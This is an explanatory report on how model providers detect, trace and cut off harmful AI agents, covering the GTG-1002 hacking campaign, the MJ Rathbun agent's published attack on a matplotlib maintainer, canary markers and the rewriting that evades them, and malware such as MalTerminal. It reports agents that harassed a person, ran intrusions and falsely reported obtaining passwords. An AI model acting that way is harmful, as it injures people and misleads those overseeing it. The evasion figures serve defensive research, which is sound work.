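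Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours on a stolen database before a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding which data to take. People decided when to move from scanning to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and what to take from the victim's network.

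Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests but doesn't show the calculation. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests at several operations per second. At two per second, 5,000 requests would take about 42 minutes, so a daily review could easily miss such a burst until it was over.

Claude also received much more data than it wrote. Anthropic took this as further evidence that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read. But an agent that reviews contracts for a law firm would also read much more than it writes. Like the request rate, this imbalance supports the claim that Claude was working autonomously but doesn't show that the work was criminal.

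According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack finally exposed the campaign. The company doesn't say which system flagged the campaign or how long the campaign had been running by then. Its account suggests that the evidence accumulated over many requests, since the individual tasks looked legitimate and the false story had led the model to comply.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. So the attackers had to check its results, and investigators could not assume that a break-in had succeeded just because Claude reported one in the transcript.

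Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. MITRE, a US non-profit, has since added the campaign to its widely used catalogue of attack techniques. The entry relies on Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation of what happened.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

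They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying the ratings would have given a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had not yet used it. The score measures how much a case should concern defenders and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

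Technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an actor used predicted it no better, with a correlation of 0.27. Four-fifths of the actors had used Claude Code, and their risk did not differ detectably from that of actors who used only the chat interface or the API.

The kind of help an actor wanted was more informative. Most used Claude to prepare for attacks, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 used it to move from one compromised computer to others in the same network, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of this gap may come from how the score is calculated, since work inside a victim's network probably raises the impact rating.

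Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous actors stand out for their orchestration, meaning how well they build software that lets the model carry out successive stages of an attack. One of the accounts they compare, GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors, yet received the maximum score of 100. The difference was that its software let Claude execute the techniques and choose the next step.

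This seems plausible, but the only evidence is one exceptional case. The study counted techniques across all 832 accounts, but it could not do the same for orchestration because ATT&CK has no category for it. Orchestration may also become less distinctive. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen GTG-1002's way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

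The share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. They also found more actors asking for help inside live networks. Better detection explains this second increase less easily, although a provider that gets better at spotting such requests will also ban more of the people who make them.

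The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to classify, so it can't show what proportion of harmful accounts Anthropic finds. It also has no legitimate users for comparison. A professional security tester may use many of the same techniques as the people in the sample, and the study doesn't measure how often a detector based on its findings would flag such testers.

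### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when harmful accounts are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them run harmful agents. If its detector flags 90% of the harmful accounts and 0.1% of the legitimate ones, it will flag 90 harmful accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones.

The detector finds 90 harmful accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 legitimate accounts, or about 1,000, so only about 8% of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct. If the provider terminated every flagged account, it would cut off about eleven legitimate customers for each harmful one.

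Now suppose a second review keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful accounts | Legitimate accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before detection | 100 | 999,900 | |
| After the first detector | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| After the second review | 85 or 86 | About 20 | 81% |

The second review makes termination much easier to defend, but 14 or 15 harmful accounts are still running. Ten of them never reach the second review because the first detector misses them, and the second review wrongly clears the other four or five.

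The provider could catch more harmful accounts by lowering the first detector's threshold. If the detector then flagged 99% of harmful accounts and 1% of legitimate ones, the provider would miss only about six harmful accounts after the same second review. But it would have to review roughly 10,100 accounts instead of 1,090, and only 32% of the accounts still flagged after review would be harmful. At one hour per account, the extra reviews would take one person more than four years.

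The second review also has to notice things that the first detector did not, which is a good reason for it to use other evidence, such as the account's history or the customer's explanation. If both rely on the same transcript, a false claim of authorised testing may mislead both, and both may wrongly flag a real tester. In the original example, if the second review kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, only 30% of the remaining flags would be right.

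Anthropic's weapons classifiers follow the same pattern on a larger scale. According to a United Nations University article, the first-stage probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges as suspicious, and the complete system flags 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would remain flagged.

These rates are per exchange, so an agent's chance of being falsely flagged grows with the number of requests it makes. If each harmless request had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, an agent that made 200 requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one. Real requests aren't independent, because each one repeats most of the previous one, and false flags probably cluster among customers who work in chemistry or biology. Still, a provider that terminated accounts after a single flag would cut off many of its busiest legitimate customers.

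Small tests can also make a detector look better than it is. The nuclear classifier made no false positives on its synthetic prompts, but even a perfect result on 300 harmless prompts would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 1%. Across a million legitimate accounts, that could mean 10,000 false alarms. A provider can measure this rate on live traffic by checking a sample of its flags. Measuring how many harmful accounts it misses is much harder, because it would have to search for them among the accounts it didn't flag.

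## Tracing a harmful act back to an account

When a provider spots a harmful agent in its own traffic, it can identify the account from the API key on each request. The owner of an attacked website may have server logs showing what the agent tried, when, and from which network addresses, but those logs don't contain the API key, because the harness sends it only to the provider. The provider has the requests in which the model chose each step, but they are mixed in with every other customer's requests.

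To connect a harmful act to an account, somebody has to find a detail that appears in both sets of records. This can take a while even when both sides are competent and willing, as it did after the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

### Why a victim may not know whom to contact

The website's owner first has to work out which provider to ask. An agent built on Claude sends a website the same kind of requests as one built on GPT, or on an open-weight model running on the operator's own computer. Chocron and colleagues find that none of the obvious leads identifies the model account. A network address usually leads to a rented server or a relay. The hosting company may know who rented the server, but not whose model the agent calls. An account on the victim's platform may lead only to a throwaway email address.

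The agent's style and timing can show that a program is at work, and perhaps which model it uses, but they don't identify the account, because many thousands of customers use the same model. Watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's text, have the same limitation, and paraphrasing can destroy them.

Even when an agent names its model, the name doesn't identify who sent it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network intrusion in which the logs show an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". This wouldn't show that Anthropic ordered the break-in, since the wrongdoer might be a single user. A court can't consider whether that person was negligent until someone links the agent to them.

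### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. His account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how he rejected a code change from the agent because the project requires a human to take part in each new contribution. The agent then researched him and posted a 1,100-word article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

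Nobody knew who ran the agent. Willison (2026) noticed that its profile on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji. These pointed to OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Hundreds of thousands of people had installed OpenClaw, so this clue did not identify the operator.

Shambaugh found from GitHub's public activity records that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack article eight hours in. This is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show whether a person told the agent to write the article. The timing didn't show where the operator lived either, because the agent often replied to other people, so its activity followed their waking hours.

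Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward and suggested that they send him a unique code, then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that they controlled the agent without revealing their name.

Someone came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. According to Shambaugh, this person described the project as a social experiment and said they had not ordered the article or read it before it appeared. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched among models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They didn't explain why they had left it running for six days after the attack.

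Shambaugh could not verify this version of events. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had only pretended to be an agent. He also found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. So the agent stopped without the public learning who ran it or which providers had served it.

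The agent read and answered comments on GitHub, so text that people wrote there probably reached its models. Two commenters on Shambaugh's blog reported that visitors had already tried to exploit this by covering the agent's pages with a string that makes Claude refuse to respond. If someone had instead posted a string that was easy to search for, a provider could have used it to find the account.

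### Placing a marker where the agent will read it

Chocron and colleagues turn this idea into a four-step protocol. They call the planted text a canary. The authority, which could be a police unit, plants it on the victim's behalf.

1. The authority studies what the agent reads, chooses one or more markers at random, keeps the choice secret and plants them in that material.
2. It notes when the agent reads them. It then asks every participating provider to search a short period around that time, with some allowance for queues and inaccurate clocks.
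3. Each provider checks the sessions that were active in that period and counts how many of the markers each one contains. The search runs inside the provider, so the authority doesn't see other customers' conversations.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions. It can then warn, throttle or suspend an account itself, or give the result to the authority for an investigation.

If the agent accepts messages, as a romance scammer's agent does, the authority can reply to it. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. An agent working through a company's servers in order will probably reach the next one soon, so the authority can leave a marked file there and set an alarm that records when something opens it.

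**Exact-text markers** are the simplest kind. The authority might add a file with an unusual name or put a made-up case number in an email, and the provider would then search for that string. Any long passage works if it appears in only one session during the search period, so text the victim has already written can also be a marker. Shambaugh's comment rejecting the code change might have worked, but other people's agents could have read the same public page, so the search period would have needed to be short.

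Matching exact text is an unreliable way to trace an act to an account. A phone agent may mishear a case number, and a harness may summarise a page before sending it to the model. A malicious operator can also paraphrase everything or replace anything that looks like an identifier.

**Markers carried by meaning** are more durable because they can persist when the wording changes. For example, a caller might sound angry and tell stories about a neighbour, or a web page might read like a local charity's. The provider detects these properties with a classifier. Many callers are angry, so the authority needs a combination of properties that few sessions share.

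The authority chooses *k* properties from a larger list, and the provider reports a match if a session contains at least *m* of them. Suppose the authority chooses five from a list of 30, and the provider requires three. If each property appeared independently in 10% of ordinary conversations, about 0.9% of them would match by chance. Requiring all five would reduce this to one in 100,000, but the provider would then miss the agent if even one property were absent.

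The operator may know all 30 properties on the list, but not which five the authority chose. To prevent a match, it has to suppress at least three of those five. If it can perfectly suppress ten properties, it succeeds about 19% of the time, and if it can suppress fifteen, it succeeds half the time. It has to suppress 28 to be certain of success. The authority can make suppression interfere with the agent's work by choosing properties the agent needs, such as what a web page is for.

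### How well the markers worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on three kinds of agent. For agents that converse with people, they generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations and used about 180,000 unmarked ones to measure false matches. For agents that collect web pages, they inserted markers into 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used about 200,000 other pages for comparison. For hacking agents, they built fifteen practice websites, each with a hidden string for the agent to find, and measured false matches on 150 unmarked sessions.

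Exact-text markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. The search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the hacking sessions. Placement mattered on web pages, where ordinary processing removed some markers before the model saw them, and in the hacking tests when a filter removed tracking codes. About 90% of markers in file names survived, compared with 24% of those in a page's hidden metadata, because the agent needs a file's name to open it.

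The filter also cut the agent's success rate from 46% to 27%, and to 9% when the filter looked specifically for planted markers. Even so, an operator can destroy an exact match by rewriting the text, so the researchers recommend these markers only for tracing operators who aren't trying to hide.

They tested markers carried by meaning against two kinds of rewriting. In the first, the operator paraphrases everything without knowing which properties might be markers. In the second, the operator has the full list of possible markers and changes every one it finds.

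| Agent | Markers required | Found with no rewriting | Found after paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web collection | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting probably works so well on conversations because a chat message may express a property only once, whereas a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text, so a rewriter is likely to miss some of the evidence. This is a serious weakness, because scams and harassment happen largely in conversation. Using more markers helps somewhat. With nine markers and a threshold of four, the provider found 99.4% of conversations without rewriting and 47% after targeted rewriting.

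Rewriting messages to remove the markers does damage, but the tests don't establish how much. In one experiment, targeted rewriting roughly doubled the length of messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. In the hacking tests, it reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% in one set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another. These experiments used different numbers of markers from those in the table, so they don't show how much damage rewriting would do in those cases. The hacking agent's rewriter was a second copy of the same small, nine-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might remove the markers with less damage.

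An operator that knows the list and the threshold can instead prevent a match by discarding every session that contains enough listed properties to produce one. But it would lose many sessions this way, because it has to count all the listed properties, while the provider counts only the secret ones. At stricter settings than those in the table, the operator would have to discard 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of hacking sessions.

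As with the account detectors described earlier, even a low false-match rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 10,000 sessions are active during the search period, a 1.5% rate would match about 150 innocent sessions, and a 10.6% rate would match about 1,060. Requiring six of seven markers on web pages cuts the false-match rate to 0.23%, or about 23 sessions, but finds only 76.7% of the marked pages.

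A second round with new markers would shorten the list of suspects. If the two rounds were independent and each had a 1.5% rate of chance matches, only two or three of those 10,000 conversations would match both times by chance. In practice, a long conversation full of common properties might match repeatedly. The agent would also have to remain reachable for the second round.

The marked web pages and hacking sessions in these tests were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have helped the classifier by giving it more text. The 3.6% figure is also rough, because each false match among the 150 hacking sessions changes the rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

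Searching for exact text should take little computation, because the provider has to examine only the sessions in the chosen period. In a benchmark of 2,000 to 13,000 documents, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the tokens that the provider already stores was about twice as fast as searching ordinary characters. Finding markers carried by meaning takes more computation, since the provider has to run a small classifier on every session or use saved calculations from the main model. The researchers did not test either method on a provider's live traffic.

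### What the protocol depends on

The authority needs to put a marker where the agent will read it. If it predicts the wrong server, the agent never reads the marker and the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate the wrong customer. If an attack ends in ten minutes, the authority may have no chance to plant a marker and would then have to rely on text the agent has already read.

The provider also needs a record of the session to search. It may not have one if the customer has a zero-retention contract, and ordinary logs may expire before a victim finds anyone able to request a search.

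Since the victim often doesn't know which provider to ask, the authority has to ask them all. If nine providers find no match, the agent may be using a tenth that refused to search. Tracing is harder when the operator switches models, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to do, because the marker may reach only the model in use at the time. But that operator also creates accounts at several providers, and a match at any of them could lead investigators to a name.

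The authority also has to be trustworthy. A government could plant a marker on a dissident's website and ask providers whose agents had read it. The request would contain only a time and a list of markers, so a provider couldn't tell from its contents whether the purpose was legitimate. Chocron and colleagues recommend accepting requests only from authorised parties, keeping records that others can audit, and having the provider's abuse team or a legal process review each request before the provider acts on it.

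A match also proves only that a session contained the marked text. To confirm that the agent did harm, the provider has to compare the rest of the session with the victim's evidence. Even then, the account may belong to an honest customer whose key someone has stolen.

### Abuse reports and legal process

A provider can trace an ordinary abuse report without new technology. If a victim sends it a distinctive email that the agent answered, along with the time, the provider can search for the email's text much as it would for a planted marker. A report that "some agent" attacked a website gives it nothing to search for. A dishonest complainant could also use a report to make a provider read a rival's conversations. The provider can limit the harm to privacy by keeping the customer's identity and prompts from the complainant.

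Unlike a complainant, a court can compel a provider to name an account holder. But investigators first have to know which provider to approach and roughly which session they want, so they may need a marker that identifies these before they can use a court order. If the order is broad rather than limited to one suspect, it could expose the private prompts of many people who merely used the same model around the same time.

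### Giving agents identifiers

Another approach is to have agents identify themselves before anything goes wrong. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving one to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and says they are most justified where an AI makes financial transactions or contacts real people. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an identifier could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them and let someone act against a particular agent that is causing harm.

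A provider can terminate a key only if the identifier leads to an account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which mean something only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that anyone on the internet can refer to. If a provider could match a global identifier to its own local record, a victim could report the identifier and the provider could find the account without searching prompts.

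*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for credentials that expire, grant only specified powers and cannot pass from one agent to another. It divides the work among the companies that make models, those that build agents and those that deploy them. But *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole process by which people and agents delegate authority, and no US federal law on AI identity.

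A malicious operator can leave the identifier out or steal someone else's. A service that deals only with agents could reject any without an identifier, but a public website can't easily do this because its human visitors and ordinary programs don't have one. MJ Rathbun openly presented itself as an AI, but this didn't reveal its owner. Identifiers also create a privacy risk for honest users, since an attacker could use them to target particular agents and their users.

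Registration would tie the identifier to a legally responsible person. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for several tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records the agent's purpose, its responsible deployer, the data it can access and its degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. Those protections give honest businesses a reason to register, but criminals have little use for them. A public register would also reveal which people and companies run which agents.

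China has built a system meant to reduce that exposure. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes how the system links each agent to a verified person without revealing that person's identity to the businesses the agent deals with. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is, while the State Information Center, a separate government agency, knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither can match an agent to a person on its own, so a legal authority has to obtain information from both to identify the owner. Services that require accountability can demand a signed proof with each call, which links the action to an agent.

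The authors, some of whom work for the organisations that run the system, acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, with no cryptographic barrier to prevent it. An operator could also register an agent under a front person's name. Their July 2026 paper appeared before the planned public launch and contains no performance measurements. As they describe it, the system traces an agent to a person, not a model account, so a provider would still need to match that person to a customer before cutting off the agent.

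## Choosing what to cut off, and what keeps running

After tracing a harmful agent to an account, a provider has to decide how much access to remove. It can block a single answer, withdraw the model from every customer, or choose something in between.

| Action | What stops | Who else it affects | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | One exchange | Usually nobody | The harness sends another request |
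| Switch to a less capable model | Work that needs the stronger model | Honest users with similar requests | The provider restores the stronger model |
| Slow the account | Work above the new limit | Everyone who shares the limit | The provider raises the limit |
| Revoke one key | New requests with that key | Every program and user sharing it | The customer re-enables or replaces the key |
| Suspend a project or organisation | New requests from all its keys | Its staff and its own customers | The provider lifts the suspension after a review |
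| Ban the person and payment method | Every account the provider can link to them | Anyone sharing the account or card | The person appeals |
| Withdraw the model | All use of the model through that provider | Every customer who relies on it | The provider restores the model |

Switching an agent to a weaker model helps only if that model can't do the harmful part of the job. OpenAI reroutes some suspicious hacking requests to a weaker model. Rerouting would do little to stop an agent that harasses people by email, because even a much older model can write a threatening message.

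Slowing an account gives a reviewer more time. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic's lowest tier of API customers could make 50 requests a minute in May 2026, and its fourth tier could make 4,000. The 42-minute burst of 5,000 requests imagined earlier for the GTG-1002 espionage group would take 100 minutes at the lower limit, about an hour longer, but the higher limit wouldn't slow it.

Customers can set some limits themselves in advance. Anthropic lets them cap a workspace's monthly spending and, for each model, its requests and tokens per minute. A company trying out a new agent could run it in a separate workspace with low limits, so that a fault would do less damage before somebody noticed.

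When Anthropic suspends an organisation for safety reasons, its servers return an error with a code meaning the organisation is on hold, and sometimes a link for appeals. Anthropic doesn't use this code for billing problems, so a harness can distinguish a suspension from an unpaid bill. Members whose own accounts are in good standing can also ask for a review.

A provider can also refuse a whole class of keys without withdrawing a model. Google announced that on 19 June 2026 its Gemini API would stop accepting keys that customers hadn't limited to particular Google services. Google wanted to prevent unauthorised use and unexpected bills. Customers could keep their access by restricting their old keys or creating new ones, but any who missed the announcement risked having their software stop working.

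### Which action fits which operator

A well-meaning operator with a faulty agent needs the agent to stop and the rest of the business to keep running. Revoking a key does this if the agent has its own key. If fifty programs share the key, the provider may do less harm by blocking particular answers until the operator can give the programs separate keys. The operator will probably fix the fault once the provider explains it, so a ban would serve no purpose.

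If the operator is malicious, the provider should suspend the organisation and every linked account at the same time, so the operator can't move work between them, and then ban the people responsible. Those people may still open new accounts.

If a thief is using an honest customer's key, revoking that key is usually enough. GitHub scans public code for Anthropic keys that developers have accidentally published and reports any it finds to Anthropic, which automatically deactivates them and emails their owners. But a thief who can log in to the customer's account can create another key. The provider may then have to suspend the whole account until its owner regains control.

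None of the actions in the table affects an operator that runs the model on its own machines. If a provider withdraws an open-weight model from its service, every downloaded copy keeps working. Withdrawing a hosted model makes the most sense when the problem is in the model itself, such as a newly discovered jailbreak that works for anyone, because closing individual accounts would leave the weakness in place.

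The provider often won't know which kind of operator it faces. GTG-1002 claimed to be doing authorised security work, which many honest customers do. Slowing the account or switching it to a weaker model can limit the damage while a reviewer investigates, and the provider can undo either step within minutes. Deleting keys or archiving a workspace is a poor choice at this stage because it may be permanent.

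### How long a deleted key keeps working

*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) measures how long Google's servers keep accepting a deleted key. In each of ten trials, Leon's team at the security company Aikido deleted a key, then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16.

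The delay arises because the deletion spreads gradually across Google's servers. A request succeeds if it reaches a server that hasn't yet registered the deletion. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Over the whole period, the median success rate was about 49% for requests from machines in the eastern United States and western Europe, but 22% for those from Southeast Asia.

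An agent could keep running through much of this period, because its harness can resend a rejected request until a server accepts it. If each step took ten seconds including retries, the agent would complete 96 steps in 16 minutes.

The delay depends on the type of key. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute, and its service account keys in about five seconds. Leon takes this as evidence that Google could fix the delay for older keys too. Google first declined, but on 22 May 2026 it reopened the report and gave it top priority.

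Leon recounts an earlier finding that an AWS key remained usable for four seconds after deletion and could create new credentials in that time. A customer who deletes a stolen key should therefore check for new keys afterwards as well as before. Google lets customers restore deleted keys, so an intruder with access to the customer's account might be able to reverse the deletion.

There is much less evidence about other providers. OpenAI's *How can I delete my API key?* warns that deleting a key may halt running applications but doesn't say how long deletion takes to take effect. In *API Key not disabled after revoked*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Jonas reported that a revoked key still worked, and people who replied guessed at a delay of seconds or minutes. One complaint can't establish how common the problem is. All these cases concern customers deleting their own keys, and a provider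 that suspends an organisation may use a faster mechanism.

### Requests, batches and hosted agents already in progress

A server checks the key when a request arrives, so a model that has already started a long answer will probably finish it unless the provider interrupts it separately. An ordinary agent can therefore make at most one more tool call in each running session.

Batch jobs are a bigger gap. A customer can send up to 100,000 requests in one batch and collect the answers later, according to Anthropic's *Batch processing*. Most batches finish within an hour, and Anthropic allows them up to 24 hours. An operator could use one batch to write 100,000 personalised scam emails and make no further requests until they were ready.

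The batch belongs to a workspace, not to the key that submitted it, so revoking the key may not cancel the batch. Anyone with another key for the same workspace can also download the results for 29 days. To stop the emails, the provider would have to cancel the batch and block the whole workspace. Even then, Anthropic may complete in-progress requests that can't be interrupted.

Agents that run on the provider's servers need separate treatment for a similar reason. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the loop, so the agent doesn't depend on the operator's harness to send each request. A session can be running, waiting for input, or retrying automatically after a temporary error, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. An operator has to interrupt a running session before archiving or deleting it.

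Deleting a session removes its history and its temporary machine but leaves the agent's configuration, its memory stores and any files the operator uploaded. Operators can schedule new sessions to start at set times, so a provider that stopped only the current session might find the same agent running again the next morning. A provider that hosts the whole agent can stop its actions as well as its access to the model, but it can cut off only model access when the harness runs elsewhere.

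### What termination leaves behind

Suppose the agent testing Northgate Dental's servers is actually working for an attacker, and the provider cuts it off after a week. By then, the agent has installed a program that lets the attacker back in and scheduled a script to copy new patient records every night. Both keep running after the cutoff because neither needs a model.

The burglar also has copies of the existing records and several staff members' passwords. The clinic can change the passwords, but nobody can make the burglar delete the copies. The agent may also have used the clinic's email account to send patients false invoices, which would still be in their inboxes.

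The harness is still running on the burglar's machine. It might test its key every hour and resume when a request succeeds, or wait for the burglar to supply another key.

At this point the provider's records may help the clinic more than terminating the key does. The transcript could contain the name of the installed program, the time the script runs and the list of stolen passwords. Without these details, the clinic would have to search every machine for unknown changes. It should still check each item, since the model may have reported successes that never happened, as Claude did when GTG-1002 used it.

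A harmful agent with a well-meaning operator also leaves problems behind when its key is terminated. The agent that sends customers manipulative messages stops sending them, but someone has to apologise to the recipients and cancel any messages already queued in the company's email system. The operator can do this much more easily than the provider, which is another reason to contact the operator quickly.

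### Malware that carries its own key

Revocation works best against malware that uses a hosted model to write its harmful code after infecting a computer. Such malware has to contain a key or fetch one. If the provider revokes the key, the malware loses the ability to generate that code on every infected machine at once, including those whose owners don't know about the infection.

*LABScon25 Replay*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes how SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for programs of this kind. The team searched for text in the format of providers' API keys in a year's worth of files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files. It found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

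Most of these keys came from harmless files whose developers had left them in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. So a key inside a suspicious file isn't enough to show that its owner is a criminal. The researchers also searched programs for prompts and used a model to judge whether each prompt was malicious.

This led to MalTerminal, a Windows program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for money, or a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Without a working API key, MalTerminal can't generate either one. But revoking the key wouldn't decrypt files already encrypted or close a reverse shell already open.

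MalTerminal shows how the defence would work, but the defence is not known to have protected a victim. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anybody used the program in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a testing tool. It called an OpenAI interface that closed in late 2023, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. The version that SentinelLABS found had therefore probably stopped working long before then, even if its key was still valid.

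An attacker can include several keys in malware so that it keeps working if one is revoked. SentinelLABS prioritized files with multiple keys for this reason, according to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*. But anyone who examines the file can find all the keys, and providers could then revoke them together. Malware that downloads a new key from its owner's server would be harder to disable.

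The right company to contact depends on where the malware sends its requests. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* found that LameHug, which Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro attribute to the Russian hacking group APT28, queried a model through Hugging Face's API, so Hugging Face could cut it off. PromptLock, an experimental ransomware program, uses OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss:20b. Dongaonkar, in *AI Meets Ransomware*, reports that PromptLock reaches the model through an interface compatible with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. OpenAI made the model but has no key to revoke in that arrangement.

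Malware can also use a model API without needing the model. Akamai notes that the SesameOp backdoor used OpenAI's API to pass instructions between attackers and infected computers. Revoking its key would cut that channel, but the backdoor would stay installed and the attackers might be able to reach it another way.

This category may be small. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on the computers of customers of Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Most of the rest were demonstrations, tests, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it. However, the customer data ended in June 2025, so it is weak evidence of how common such malware is now.

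Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a type of ransomware. Several researchers believe its developers wrote it partly with a model's help. Terminating the developers' account might have delayed the next version, but it would not have stopped finished copies, which contain their own code and run without a model.

### Stopping abruptly, or watching first

Even when an agent is doing harm, a sudden stop can add to the damage. Suppose a company's agent is moving customer orders from an old database to a new one. It has switched the website to the new database but copied only 60% of the orders when it loses access to its model. Customers can no longer see the orders that weren't copied.

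Databases guard against a simpler version of this problem by grouping changes into a transaction, which either completes or has no effect. If a connection fails halfway through a transaction, the database discards the partial change. But an agent's job may consist of many transactions, with a model call between them to decide the next step, and the database has no record that they belong together.

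The agent may also have temporarily switched off a safeguard. If it has paused a company's backups during the move and intends to restart them at the end, termination leaves them off until someone notices.

A provider could give the agent a few more requests to leave things in order. This is reasonable for a faulty agent whose operator is cooperating, but it relies on the same model that was causing the trouble. It would also give a malicious operator time to steal more. The provider usually can't tell from a transcript whether stopping now is safer than stopping in ten minutes, because it sees only what the harness sends.

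Operators are better placed to limit the damage from an abrupt stop. Their harnesses already have to cope with outages and rate limits, which interrupt agents without warning. An operator can save a list of unfinished steps, write a script to undo them and set up an alert to a person. With these precautions in place, a termination should cause little more damage than an ordinary outage, so the risk of an abrupt stop is a weak reason to leave a seriously harmful agent running.

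A provider may protect more people by waiting before it cuts off an attacker. An attacker who loses one account may move to others that the provider hasn't found, or to another company's model. By watching for a few hours, the provider might find those other accounts and identify more victims. In the GTG-1002 case, however, Anthropic banned accounts while it was still investigating.

The case for waiting is weaker when the provider has kept good records. A provider with 30 days of transcripts can terminate an account immediately and search them afterwards for victims and linked accounts. If the customer has zero data retention, the provider may have nothing to search, so watching the agent live is more useful. But waiting still means the provider knowingly supplies the model for an attack. Waiting is easiest to justify if the provider can block the most damaging answers in the meantime and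 warn the people at risk. If the provider sees the agent copying a hospital's records, it should cut the agent off at once.

### What providers document

*Beyond Training* includes an off switch among 20 measures for governing models in use. The term covers slowing access after misuse, suspending a customer, retiring a model on a published timetable and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. The paper rates the measure as currently deployable.

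The evidence behind that rating is uneven. For Anthropic, the paper cites the enforcement powers described earlier. For OpenAI and AWS, it cites procedures for retiring models or services with advance notice, which help honest customers plan but don't stop a harmful agent. Google has similar procedures, along with rules for granting and revoking access to designated models such as Claude Mythos and Fable. The paper doesn't cite any provider's plan for shutting down its whole platform in an emergency.

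This understates what OpenAI has published, since its guidance on GPT-5 and on cybersecurity also covers suspensions. But the paper's account of the off switch still gives no timeframe for a suspension to take effect and doesn't cover batches or hosted agents that are still running. A customer planning for a suspension, or a regulator assessing one, would need both pieces of information.

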